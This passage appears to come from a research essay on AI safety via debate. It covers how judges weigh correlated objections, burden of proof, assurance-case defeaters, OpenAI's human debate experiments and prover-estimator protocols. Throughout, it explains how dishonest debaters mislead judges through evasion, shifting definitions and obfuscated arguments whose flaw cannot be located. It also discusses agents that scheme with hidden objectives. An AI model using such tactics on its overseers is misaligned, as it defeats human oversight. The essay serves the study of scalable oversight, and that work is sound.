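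An objection matters when it challenges an assumption shared by every line of evidence for a conclusion, even if any one line would be enough. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Together the papers make scheming look very unlikely if they are independent, but all ten might assume the same theory of how such agents behave. If the papers are independent and each has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all ten papers mislead when it is, that chance is at least 10%.

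Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to AI agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and research that shares methods and assumptions. Some correlations are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not, and a group of papers can be jointly dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods, including debate, do not satisfactorily combine correlated, uncertain judgements.

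The same problem limits the value of adding a second grader to the sycophancy plan. If each grader has a 30% chance of mistaking formatting for firmness, the chance that both do is 9% if their errors are independent, but it could be close to 30% if they learned from similar data.

A judge who scores objections one by one can also count the same doubt several times, which rewards a critic for rewording it. Suppose a critic writes that the grader may favour formatted answers, that it may favour a confident tone, and that nobody has compared its marks with people's. The judge gives each objection a 20% chance of being fatal. If the objections are independent, the chance that at least one is fatal is 49%, above the 44% threshold for rejection. If they are three ways of saying that the grader may not measure sycophancy, the chance is only 20%, and the judge should not reject the work.

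The judge can guard against this by grouping objections by the assumption they attack, then asking whether each would still be worrying if the others had been answered. Here, having people mark a sample of the answers would largely settle all three. Grouping also takes judgement, and a judge who treats separate problems as one will underestimate the danger.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Often neither side has produced any evidence about an assumption, and the verdict depends on whose job it was. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, describe a computer model that assigns this job separately for each premise of an argument. They distinguish three kinds:

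- An ordinary premise needs support from the side making the argument, even if nobody questions it.
- An assumption holds until somebody questions it, after which the side making the argument has to support it.
- An exception defeats the argument only if the challenger produces evidence for it.

The word "assumption" is narrower here than in ordinary use, where it could cover a premise of any kind.

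The model builds on critical questions, which are standard ways to challenge a common type of argument. For an argument that a statement is plausible because an expert asserts it, Walton listed six:

1. How credible is the expert as a source?
2. Is the person an expert in the relevant field?
3. Does the testimony imply the statement?
4. Is the expert reliable?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. Does evidence support the statement?

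Argumentation theorists have disagreed about what happens when somebody asks such a question. On one theory, the argument fails until its proponent answers; on the other, the question has no force until the questioner backs it with evidence. Gordon and colleagues think it depends on the question. They treat the expert's credibility and the existence of supporting evidence as assumptions, which the proponent must defend once asked. They treat unreliability and disagreement with other experts as exceptions, which the questioner must support with evidence, since it is easier to produce one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there has never been one. In both cases, the burden should fall on the side with better access to the evidence.

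This principle gives sensible results for the sycophancy plan. The proposer has the grader and can test it, so the proposer should offer some evidence that it is reliable once the critic questions it. Only the proposer knows how many runs it discarded, so again the critic only needs to ask. A critic who can read the software should have to find the bug it alleges, but if the proposer withholds the code, the burden of proof should shift to the proposer. That the plan has a control group is an ordinary premise, which the proposer supported by describing the untreated copy.

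Courts distinguish the burden of producing some evidence from the burden of persuading the jury. In Gordon and colleagues' example of a murder trial, the defence must first produce evidence of self-defence, such as a witness to an attack. The prosecution must then persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defence. If the testimony is equally strong on both sides, the claim of self-defence survives. In a civil case over the same killing, the defendant would have the burden of persuasion, so equally strong testimony would not be enough.

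A debate could work in a similar way. The critic would have to give a specific reason for doubt, and the proposer would then have to persuade the judge that *p* is below *p*\*. The standard of proof would vary with the stakes, as it does in court.

When there is no evidence, a burden rule in effect supplies a value for *p*. The judge treats a questioned assumption as false if the proposer offers no support, and an exception as absent if the critic offers no evidence. This is a crude rule. If too many premises count as assumptions, a critic can win by asking more questions than the proposer has room to answer. But if too many count as exceptions, the judge will miss flaws that only the proposer could discover. Gordon and colleagues regard the classification of premises as a policy choice for each field.

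Carneades is also limited as a guide for judges because it has no rules about turns, length or when to stop. Its designers built it to test claims, and left open whether it would suit discussions that start with a problem and look for a solution. It also does not factor in how much depends on a conclusion, since an argument fails if any of its premises fails.

### How engineers record and close doubts

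Safety engineers routinely use similar ideas when they write assurance cases, which include safety cases. They call a doubt about some part of the case a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. The style objection is undermining, and the single-run objection is undercutting because the difference could be luck even if the measurements are accurate.

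Bloomfield and Rushby use a case from the Second World War to show how much an undercutting defeater can matter. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Because the data covered only planes that had survived, the statistician Abraham Wald inferred that planes hit heavily in the engines had not come back. He advised putting the armour where the returning planes had no holes. His objection reversed the decision even though the data were correct.

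Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out what should happen to a doubt:

1. Somebody attaches it to a particular part of the case. At this point it can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here".
2. The engineers investigate, and either dismiss the doubt or sharpen it into a specific claim with its own argument and evidence.
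3. If the claim proves false, they mark the defeater as refuted. If it proves true, they change the case, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw explicitly as a residual risk.
4. They can keep a refuted defeater on file as commentary, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

Until the engineers have dealt with a doubt, they treat the claim it attacks, and every claim that depends on that claim, as unsupported rather than false. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), compares the record of defeaters to a hazard log, the running list of dangers that safety engineers keep.

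For the sycophancy plan, the style objection would be attached to the claim that the grader's marks measure deference to the user. If removing the formatting did not change the marks, the proposer would record the result and close the objection. A critic who then raised "some subtler feature of style" would have to open a new entry and explain what the completed test had missed.

The engineers' rule for when to stop resembles the definition of materiality. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the case is ready when its developers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They judge each doubt by its risk, which combines its likelihood with its worst consequences. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern, so the developers must remove or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it ("10 might be OK, but not 100"). The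 developers may leave minor doubts in place if their combined risk is manageable. Negligible doubts, such as some automated warnings about programming style, stay below the threshold even in large numbers.

The same arithmetic applies to research proposals. Suppose a plan's value exceeds the alternative's by 4, and each minor doubt about the plan has a 5% chance of being right and would reduce its value by 1 if it were. Each doubt then lowers the plan's expected value by 0.05. Ten such doubts lower it by 0.5, far less than the plan's lead, but a hundred lower it by 5, which is more than the lead.

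Investigators also have to decide which doubts to examine first. Barrett and colleagues start with those that threaten the logic of the argument or would force the largest changes. They rank the rest by adding the probability that a doubt is right to the confidence gained by refuting it, with adjustable weights, and dividing by the effort of investigating. Because the score adds these terms, a doubt that is 90% likely to be right but makes no difference can outrank one that is 30% likely to be right and affects confidence by 0.5. With equal weights and effort, the first scores 0.9 and the second 0.8. Multiplying probability by consequences, as in the value of a check, avoids this problem.

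A simpler measure is the number of doubts resolved out of the number raised. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) calls this a "Baconian probability" and notes that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. A proposer who has answered nine of ten objections may have left the only important one open, and a critic can change the ratio by adding trivial objections.

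Evidence that the routine improves decisions is limited. Barrett and colleagues cite reports from practitioners, including an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Bloomfield and Rushby say reviewers have long challenged assurance cases, but recording the challenges systematically is new and needs more evaluation.

One part of the routine, treating the whole case as unsupported while any doubt is open, would be dangerous in debate training, because a critic rewarded for winning will raise as many doubts as the word limit allows. The rule works for engineers because they can keep investigating until they have resolved or accepted every doubt, and because raising a doubt is supposed to help improve the case. A judge in a debate could still require the critic to identify which part of the work each objection attacks, and keep a record of the answers,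 without presuming that every open objection is right.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

The judge only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold, so a rough scale may be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest letting experts describe their opinions in words and assigning representative numbers, such as 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "surprised". With a threshold of 0.44, a judge who would be surprised to see the assumption fail can accept the work. A judge who is neutral should test if possible and otherwise reject. If the plausible range for *p* runs from 0.3 to 0.6, the formula gives no clear answer.

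More elaborate calculations don't remove the difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases, made small changes to the original authors' examples, and got implausible results from all twelve. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods were also trying to judge whether the argument was sound, a job better left to logic. They give little weight to the absolute values from their own method and use it mainly to compare versions of an argument.

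Barrett and colleagues propose asking a panel of language models for the probabilities, using a variation of the Delphi method for pooling expert opinion. They value this mainly because others can reproduce the estimates. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may all be wrong in the same way. Human experts can't easily replace the models, since they often disagree about the merits of the same proposal.

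In debate training, the critic and proposer argue while the judge is still estimating how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. The critic is rewarded more for raising these estimates, and the proposer for lowering them. The formula stops the judge from rejecting good work over a flaw it recognises as trivial, but a critic can still persuade the judge that an imaginary flaw is probable and serious.

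Sometimes there is no basis for an estimate. The safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined relies on monitoring after release to deal with new kinds of cyberattack, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. But the monitoring might be too slow. To assess that risk, someone would have to estimate how likely and how harmful these attacks are, and the safety case relies on monitoring because they are unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the system can cope with whatever happens.

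For a research proposal, the nearest equivalent is to approve a small first stage. If the judge can stop early and recover most of the money when the assumption fails, *V*₀ might rise from 1 to 5, and the threshold would rise from 0.44 to 0.8. The judge could then accept the plan with only a vague idea of *p*. This works only if the judge can see the failure in time. A pilot study would quickly expose software that crashes, but a grader that mistakes formatting for firmness would give the same encouraging results in the pilot as in the full experiment.

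## What happened when people debated and judged

However carefully a judge weighs objections, both sides are trying to influence the judge's estimates. A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 testing how well judges cope with this, using people in all the roles. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the reasoning with the example of a company that pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. This encourages lazy and incorrect answers, and a model trained on laypeople's verdicts would have the same incentive. The team hoped that rules that rewarded honesty in human experts would also work for models.

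### Physics puzzles with one honest debater

Each debate had two debaters who understood a problem and a judge who didn't. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and was free to mislead. Most of the problems came from a book called *Thinking Physics*, and they were short, confusing and nearly free of calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.)

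Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target high because they wanted honesty to have an obvious, systematic advantage rather than a small statistical edge. They report failures and repairs, but not a success rate.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and crowd workers, who tended to rush, read the transcripts and voted. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate. The results were still unreliable, so careless judging was not the whole problem.

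These debates can show only so much about open-ended work, because the team looked for questions with one clearly right answer. While preparing the dishonest case for several promising questions, they found that the wording allowed a reasonable argument for the supposedly wrong answer, and they hoped to reword such questions until only one answer was correct. Having one correct answer made it possible to say which debater deserved to win, but a research proposal usually can't be reworded until experts agree about it.

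### How dishonest debaters escaped

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often evade a question by ignoring it or pretending not to understand it. This kept the honest debater from exposing the flaw in their argument, which in theory should decide the debate. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered. In many debates, the two sides ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best points.

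The danger discussed so far is that a bad objection succeeds, but here good objections failed because the other side never had to answer them. A written record of open objections, like the one safety engineers keep, would at least show the judge which questions the debater had dodged.

Other dishonest debaters took control of the framing by breaking the problem down in the wrong way, then made statements that were each true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater can't point to a false statement in such an argument and has to explain to a non-expert why the whole approach is mistaken.

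Shifting definitions caused even more trouble. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water doesn't spill because the air no longer takes up room below the surface. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning defended the step under attack. Judges couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, since an honest debater limited to a few hundred characters will be ambiguous too.

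Researchers have kept studying debate without a fixed structure. In *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) consider it as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

### When the honest side could only attack

Debates seemed to go worse when a dishonest debater made a compelling case first and the honest debater was left attacking it than when the honest debater had a constructive case of their own. This is some evidence against the idea that the critic has the easier job. An objection may take less work to make than to answer, but it also has to persuade the judge.

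I think part of the explanation is that these judges had to choose between two answers.

A debater who only points out a gap in one answer doesn't give the judge anything to believe instead, and an explanation with a gap can look better than no explanation. A critic of a research proposal is in a stronger position, because the judge can reject the proposal without accepting an alternative. The honest attackers also faced opponents whose individual statements were often true, so they had no single error to expose.

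The observation is the team's impression from its own debates, without counts, and it shouldn't carry much weight alone. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was also concerned about asymmetries between attack and defence, which are known to occur in competitive policy debate. The team responded by giving both debaters the same jobs. Each would present a constructive argument and attack the other's, and both would write at the same time so that neither gained from going first or last.

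### The revised rules

By the end of 2019, a debate went like this:

1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both simultaneously write an argument of two to four supporting claims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, can have at most 250 characters.
3. Both simultaneously write objections to the other's argument, again with 250 characters in total.
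4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection they receive. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it attacked.
5. If there are challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. To test the rules under bad conditions, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
6. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge looks mainly at the last round. The judge decides whether the claim plus the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone.

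Recursion, the team's term for going deeper into one disputed point, stops a debater from changing the subject, but it made ambiguity worse because each new round separates a short phrase from its context. The team therefore added cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from just after the opponent wrote a statement, before the opponent learned which part of the argument would be attacked. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters. The questioner can ask about ten times and show the judge the most useful exchange.

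Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues partly that two primes lie "between 5 and 10", which is true only if 5 is included. The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether "between" includes 5. If it doesn't, the range contains only one prime. If it does, the argument counts 5 twice, once in this range and once among the numbers up to 5. The copy has to choose without knowing which mistake the honest debater will point out, and if different copies choose differently, the judge can see the contradiction.

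Human debaters can't be copied as easily as models, so they needed a substitute. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the earlier round, hold the opponent to a definition and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could otherwise keep going back indefinitely.

Cross-examination could also hold a critic to a specific objection. For example, if a critic says that the grader in the sycophancy plan may be reacting to style, the proposer could ask a copy of the critic which features of style it means and what test would settle the matter. If the critic later switches to a subtler feature, the proposer can show the judge the copy's earlier answer.

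### The larger-models objection under these rules

The team designed the rules for physics questions, but they can also be applied to the sycophancy plan. In this example, the opening claim is that the judge should approve the plan, and the critic argues against approval. The proposer writes that the two copies of the model differ only in their fine-tuning, that both answer the same questions, and that a lower rate of giving in would show that the method works at this size. The critic objects to the last claim, saying that the method may fail on much larger models.

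The proposer can concede that the method may fail on much larger models. Since the plan contains no promise that it will work on them, this leaves the case for approval about as strong as before.

If the proposer challenges the objection instead, the judge next compares the statement that success would show the method works at this size with a version adding that the method may fail on much larger models. The judge could reasonably find the longer version more accurate and helpful, because the addition is true and some readers would want to know it. The critic would then win the whole debate, and the judge would reject the plan over an objection that gives no reason to reject it. Any true and relevant addition can win once the debate has moved to a supporting claim, because the comparison picks out material objections only when the claim under discussion is the decision itself.

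The proposer should therefore concede this objection and challenge the false one about the control group, which it should be able to refute by pointing to the untreated copy. But if a debate ends with every objection conceded, the judge is instructed to assume that each one would more likely than not have proved valid.

Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that the incentives made this instruction wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from making any objection that has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater should challenge it only if challenging gives a better chance of winning than conceding. Suppose the objection has a 15% chance of succeeding, and conceding it would lower the honest debater's chance of winning from 90% to 88%. Challenging it would lower that chance to 85%, so the honest debater should concede even though the objection is probably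 wrong. A judge who treats the concession as an admission that the objection is right will be misled.

The team revised the rules again in 2020. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a rule that a debater who wants to choose the next disputed point must give up a small part of their score. This was meant to stop dishonest debaters from returning to the same question indefinitely, but a similar penalty could discourage trivial objections. The team also changed how the judge scored probabilities. If the honest answer is that something is 98% likely and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever looks better once the outcome is known will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The new scoring took account of how far each probability was from the truth, so overconfidence no longer gave a debater an advantage.

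### A flaw that nobody can find

None of these changes solved the problem that Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters knew was false, but neither could say which step was wrong.

Barnes had run into an early case while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, ignoring friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that the water would travel further from one pipe. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules at the time, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

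A debater can construct such arguments deliberately. They choose a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that this claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend it with further claims chosen in the same way. After enough repetitions, the argument probably contains several false claims, but the debater doesn't know which ones, so they can't reveal them under cross-examination.

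The honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who says it probably contains a mistake but can't point to one. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If one of an argument's 200 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A judge who initially put the probability of such a flaw at 50%, and found nothing in those ten steps, should lower it only to about 49%.

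Barnes and Christiano also give a simplified example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. An honest debater can use a mathematical test to prove that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of those statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. In this example, the judge might notice that the honest proof is much easier to check than the dishonest one. In the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments looked more alike. The honest ones could also run to dozens of steps, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right verdict.

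This complicates the advice that a critic should give specific grounds. A judge should normally ignore a complaint like "There is a mistake somewhere", but in these debates it was true, material and the best that an honest expert could offer. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more conclusions than they can prove step by step to a layperson, because much of their confidence comes from experience. For example, a senior researcher may be right to expect a proposal to fail without being able to say which step will go wrong.

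One partial remedy is to trust only arguments that are short enough to check, or that would be wrong only if they contained many errors. That favours proposals with several independent lines of evidence, like Peirce's cable. Later protocols are designed to make obfuscation a losing strategy, under assumptions of their own. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they don't report how many judges fell for them, so the finding is limited as evidence about judges. They also note that obfuscation was less obviously useful in free-text debates, where dishonest debaters had easier tricks.

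### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) began each debate without a strong view of the question. Someone who evaluates research usually has one, and so weighs an objection against what they already believe.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. On supersonic aircraft, one of the ten topics, a judge might start out thinking that none had ever existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. A comparison group used a set-up called consultancy, in which judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. The study collected 507 human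 decisions across all its conditions.

In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is less impressive. Of the 92 judges, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed by coin toss, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. Since the group started below 50%, some of the gain could come from judges who lost confidence in a false belief and then guessed. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, so it had fewer errors to correct.

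Grouping judges and weighting their independent votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy. Judges who talked a debate over in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the other two changes were significant. The larger models still ended well above the human judges, probably because they already knew many of the answers. A persuasive argument for the wrong side can mislead such a judge on more questions than a good argument can correct.

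An unanswered objection can do similar damage to people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19.

 

Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a lone AI adviser disagreed with their initial beliefs. Across both groups of judges, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that debate led to more accurate verdicts than a lone adviser did. This is a reason to let the proposer reply, at least when the judge can't check the objection.

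In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about detective stories. Rhetorical tactics such as padding and jargon shifted their verdicts toward whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right. Speaking order also affected the verdicts, which supports the OpenAI team's decision to have both debaters write at once.

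### When the judge has seen the AI's answer

In debate training, the judge reads the proposer's work before any objection to it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how much an AI's answer influences people who see it before evaluating it. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a language model they knew was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the people first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

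Reading both arguments made people less deferential. On average, they multiplied their odds on the model's preferred answer by about three, compared with about five for people who had not read both. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although this comparison was not planned in advance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants were right 71% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer. The people who had not read both arguments also assigned more accurate probabilities, probably because trusting a model that is usually right is a good policy on average. An argument for the other side therefore seems most valuable when the work is wrong, which is also when the judge has least reason to expect an error.

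In the second experiment, people had much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question after seeing GPT-4's answer. Researching online made participants more confident in that answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct response. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can also contain many true statements, and someone who verifies them may reasonably but mistakenly trust the conclusion.

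Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Like a critic's objections, each question identified something that might be wrong. The list didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so participants who followed the list may have spent much of their 20 minutes on points that didn't matter. Ten other people worked without AI and also averaged 73%, but two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment.

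## What the theory of debate assumes about objections

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge. Honest play can win only if the honest side can find the flaw in a bad argument and the exchange ends at a question the judge can settle. Theorists have tried to work out exactly when this happens, and open-ended work meets some of their conditions much better than others.

### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

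Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It doesn't stop as soon as the judge feels ready to decide, because the judge would have picked Bali after the second statement and perhaps Alaska after the third.

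To see how far this could go, they replaced the judge with a simple program *H*, which reads a question *q*, an answer *x* and a rebuttal *y*, and returns 1 if the answer survives. The first agent can win if

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is an answer that survives every possible rebuttal. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the same simple judge settle much harder questions.

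For example, suppose a proposer states how many primes lie below a million and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the critic says which. The proposer splits that half again, and after about twenty splits the two sides disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

At every split, the critic has to know which half contains an error. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know. Real debaters have limits, and in the OpenAI experiments a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither side could find.

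Unlike most debate training, the 2018 game also allows both agents to give the same answer, so neither has to attack an answer it believes. A critic has much less reason to agree with the proposer if it gains whatever reward the proposer loses.

### When the last question has no agreed answer

The debate about primes ends with a fact that anyone can check. Suppose instead that a critic of the sycophancy plan objects that the mistaken opinions in the test don't sound like those of real users. The proposer replies that they come from public forums. The critic says that people on forums are more stubborn than people talking to a chatbot, and the proposer points out that some of the opinions are tentative. Eventually the judge has to decide whether the opinions are realistic enough, but the plan never stated how realistic they had to be, and two experienced researchers could read every one of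 them and disagree.

In the formula above, *H* would return 1 for one researcher and 0 for the other. Each side then does best by steering the debate toward questions on which this judge tends to agree with it, and honesty may give no advantage.

Irving and colleagues anticipated parts of this problem. They note that two agents can't usefully debate a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin. The objection about much larger models has the same flaw. They also doubted that examining one consideration at a time would always work when a conclusion combines many pieces of weak evidence. They suggested making debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

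They also proposed asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, which is a useful check. If the opinion still swings back and forth at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question, though a steady opinion could still be wrong.

### Who wins when the question stays open

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. But they recognized that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. A judge who must pick a winner needs a default rule for open questions, and both obvious rules can lead to errors.

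| Default rule | Flawed work, but nobody can locate the flaw | Sound work, but nobody can dismiss the doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work stands unless the critic shows a flaw | Wrongly accepted | Rightly accepted |
| The objection stands unless the proposer answers it | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected |

A proposer gains from flaws that are hard to find under the first rule, while a critic gains from doubts that are hard to dismiss under the second. Barnes and Christiano found no obvious way to distinguish the two kinds of work.

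Counting errors in past debates is a poor way to choose between the rules. If 20 of every 100 unresolved proposals are flawed, accepting them all produces 20 mistakes and rejecting them all produces 80, so the first rule looks much better. But proposers trained under that rule learn that they aren't penalized for well-hidden flaws. If the number of flawed proposals rises to 70, accepting them all produces 70 mistakes. Critics trained under the second rule similarly learn to create unresolved doubts about sound proposals that the judge would otherwise have accepted.

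Kenton and colleagues used a narrow version of the second rule in their experiment with mathematics problems. They told the judge that a solution could use standard undergraduate results without proof, but was incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without fully proving it. This stops a proposer from inventing a theorem, but it also rejects some correct solutions that cite real theorems without proving them. The rule is workable because mathematicians roughly agree on what undergraduates learn. Researchers have no comparable list of assumptions that a proposal may leave unstated.

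### Making the critic put a number on its doubts

A critic who suspects a flaw but can't find it could report how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, built a protocol around this idea. They call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. A debate goes like this:

1. The proposer answers the question, and the critic gives a probability that the main claim is true.
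2. The proposer says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The critic assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The rules compare the critic's earlier probability for the claim with the one its new numbers imply. The proposer gains if the two differ in the direction it predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
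5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the claim.
6. In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining statement, and the rules compare the critic's probability with the ruling.

In each round the proposer receives

*s* × *a* × (*v* − *p*)

and the critic loses the same amount. Here *p* is the critic's earlier probability and *v* is the newly implied one, or the judge's ruling of 1 or 0 in the last round. The proposer's prediction *a* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and *s* is the stake, which grows from round to round.

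Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the proposer picks one and predicts "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Predicting "too high" also averages zero. On average, the proposer gains nothing from hiding the flaw, even though the critic never finds it.

If all ten subclaims are true and the proposer knows this, the proposer predicts "too low" and gains 0.1 every time. A critic that put the chance at only 50% would lose 0.5. The critic therefore loses something for unfounded doubt, and more for exaggerated doubt, provided that the judge can confirm the last subclaim.

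Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest proposer can guarantee a small positive reward if it has a suitable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly. They also prove that there is always a critic that limits a dishonest proposer's reward. Against that critic, a proposer that is wrong on a fifth of the questions can average only about four-fifths of the honest reward. This limit applies to the average over many questions, so an individual verdict can still be wrong.

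The critic doesn't need much more computing power than the proposer as long as each claim has few subclaims, but every extra subclaim multiplies the bound on the critic's work by more than eight. The critic must also know roughly what the proposer knows, which is plausible when both are copies of one model. The theory doesn't cover a proposer that knows where its flaw is and can hide it from the critic.

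### One shaky assumption or ten necessary ones

The guarantee for honest proposers depends on a condition called stability. Suppose someone's answers to the subclaims are each wrong with probability at most ε, in any combination. An argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

The smaller ρ is, the less a set of small errors can affect the conclusion. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is 4.

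The condition allows a plan that depends on a single doubtful assumption. If the sycophancy plan depends only on whether the grader measures deference, a 30% doubt about the grader is a 30% doubt about the plan, and ρ is 1. The debate can then focus on the grader. But the honest proposer is supposed to know whether the grader works, and the judge is supposed to be able to confirm the answer. If nobody knows, the proposer has to test the grader or claim less.

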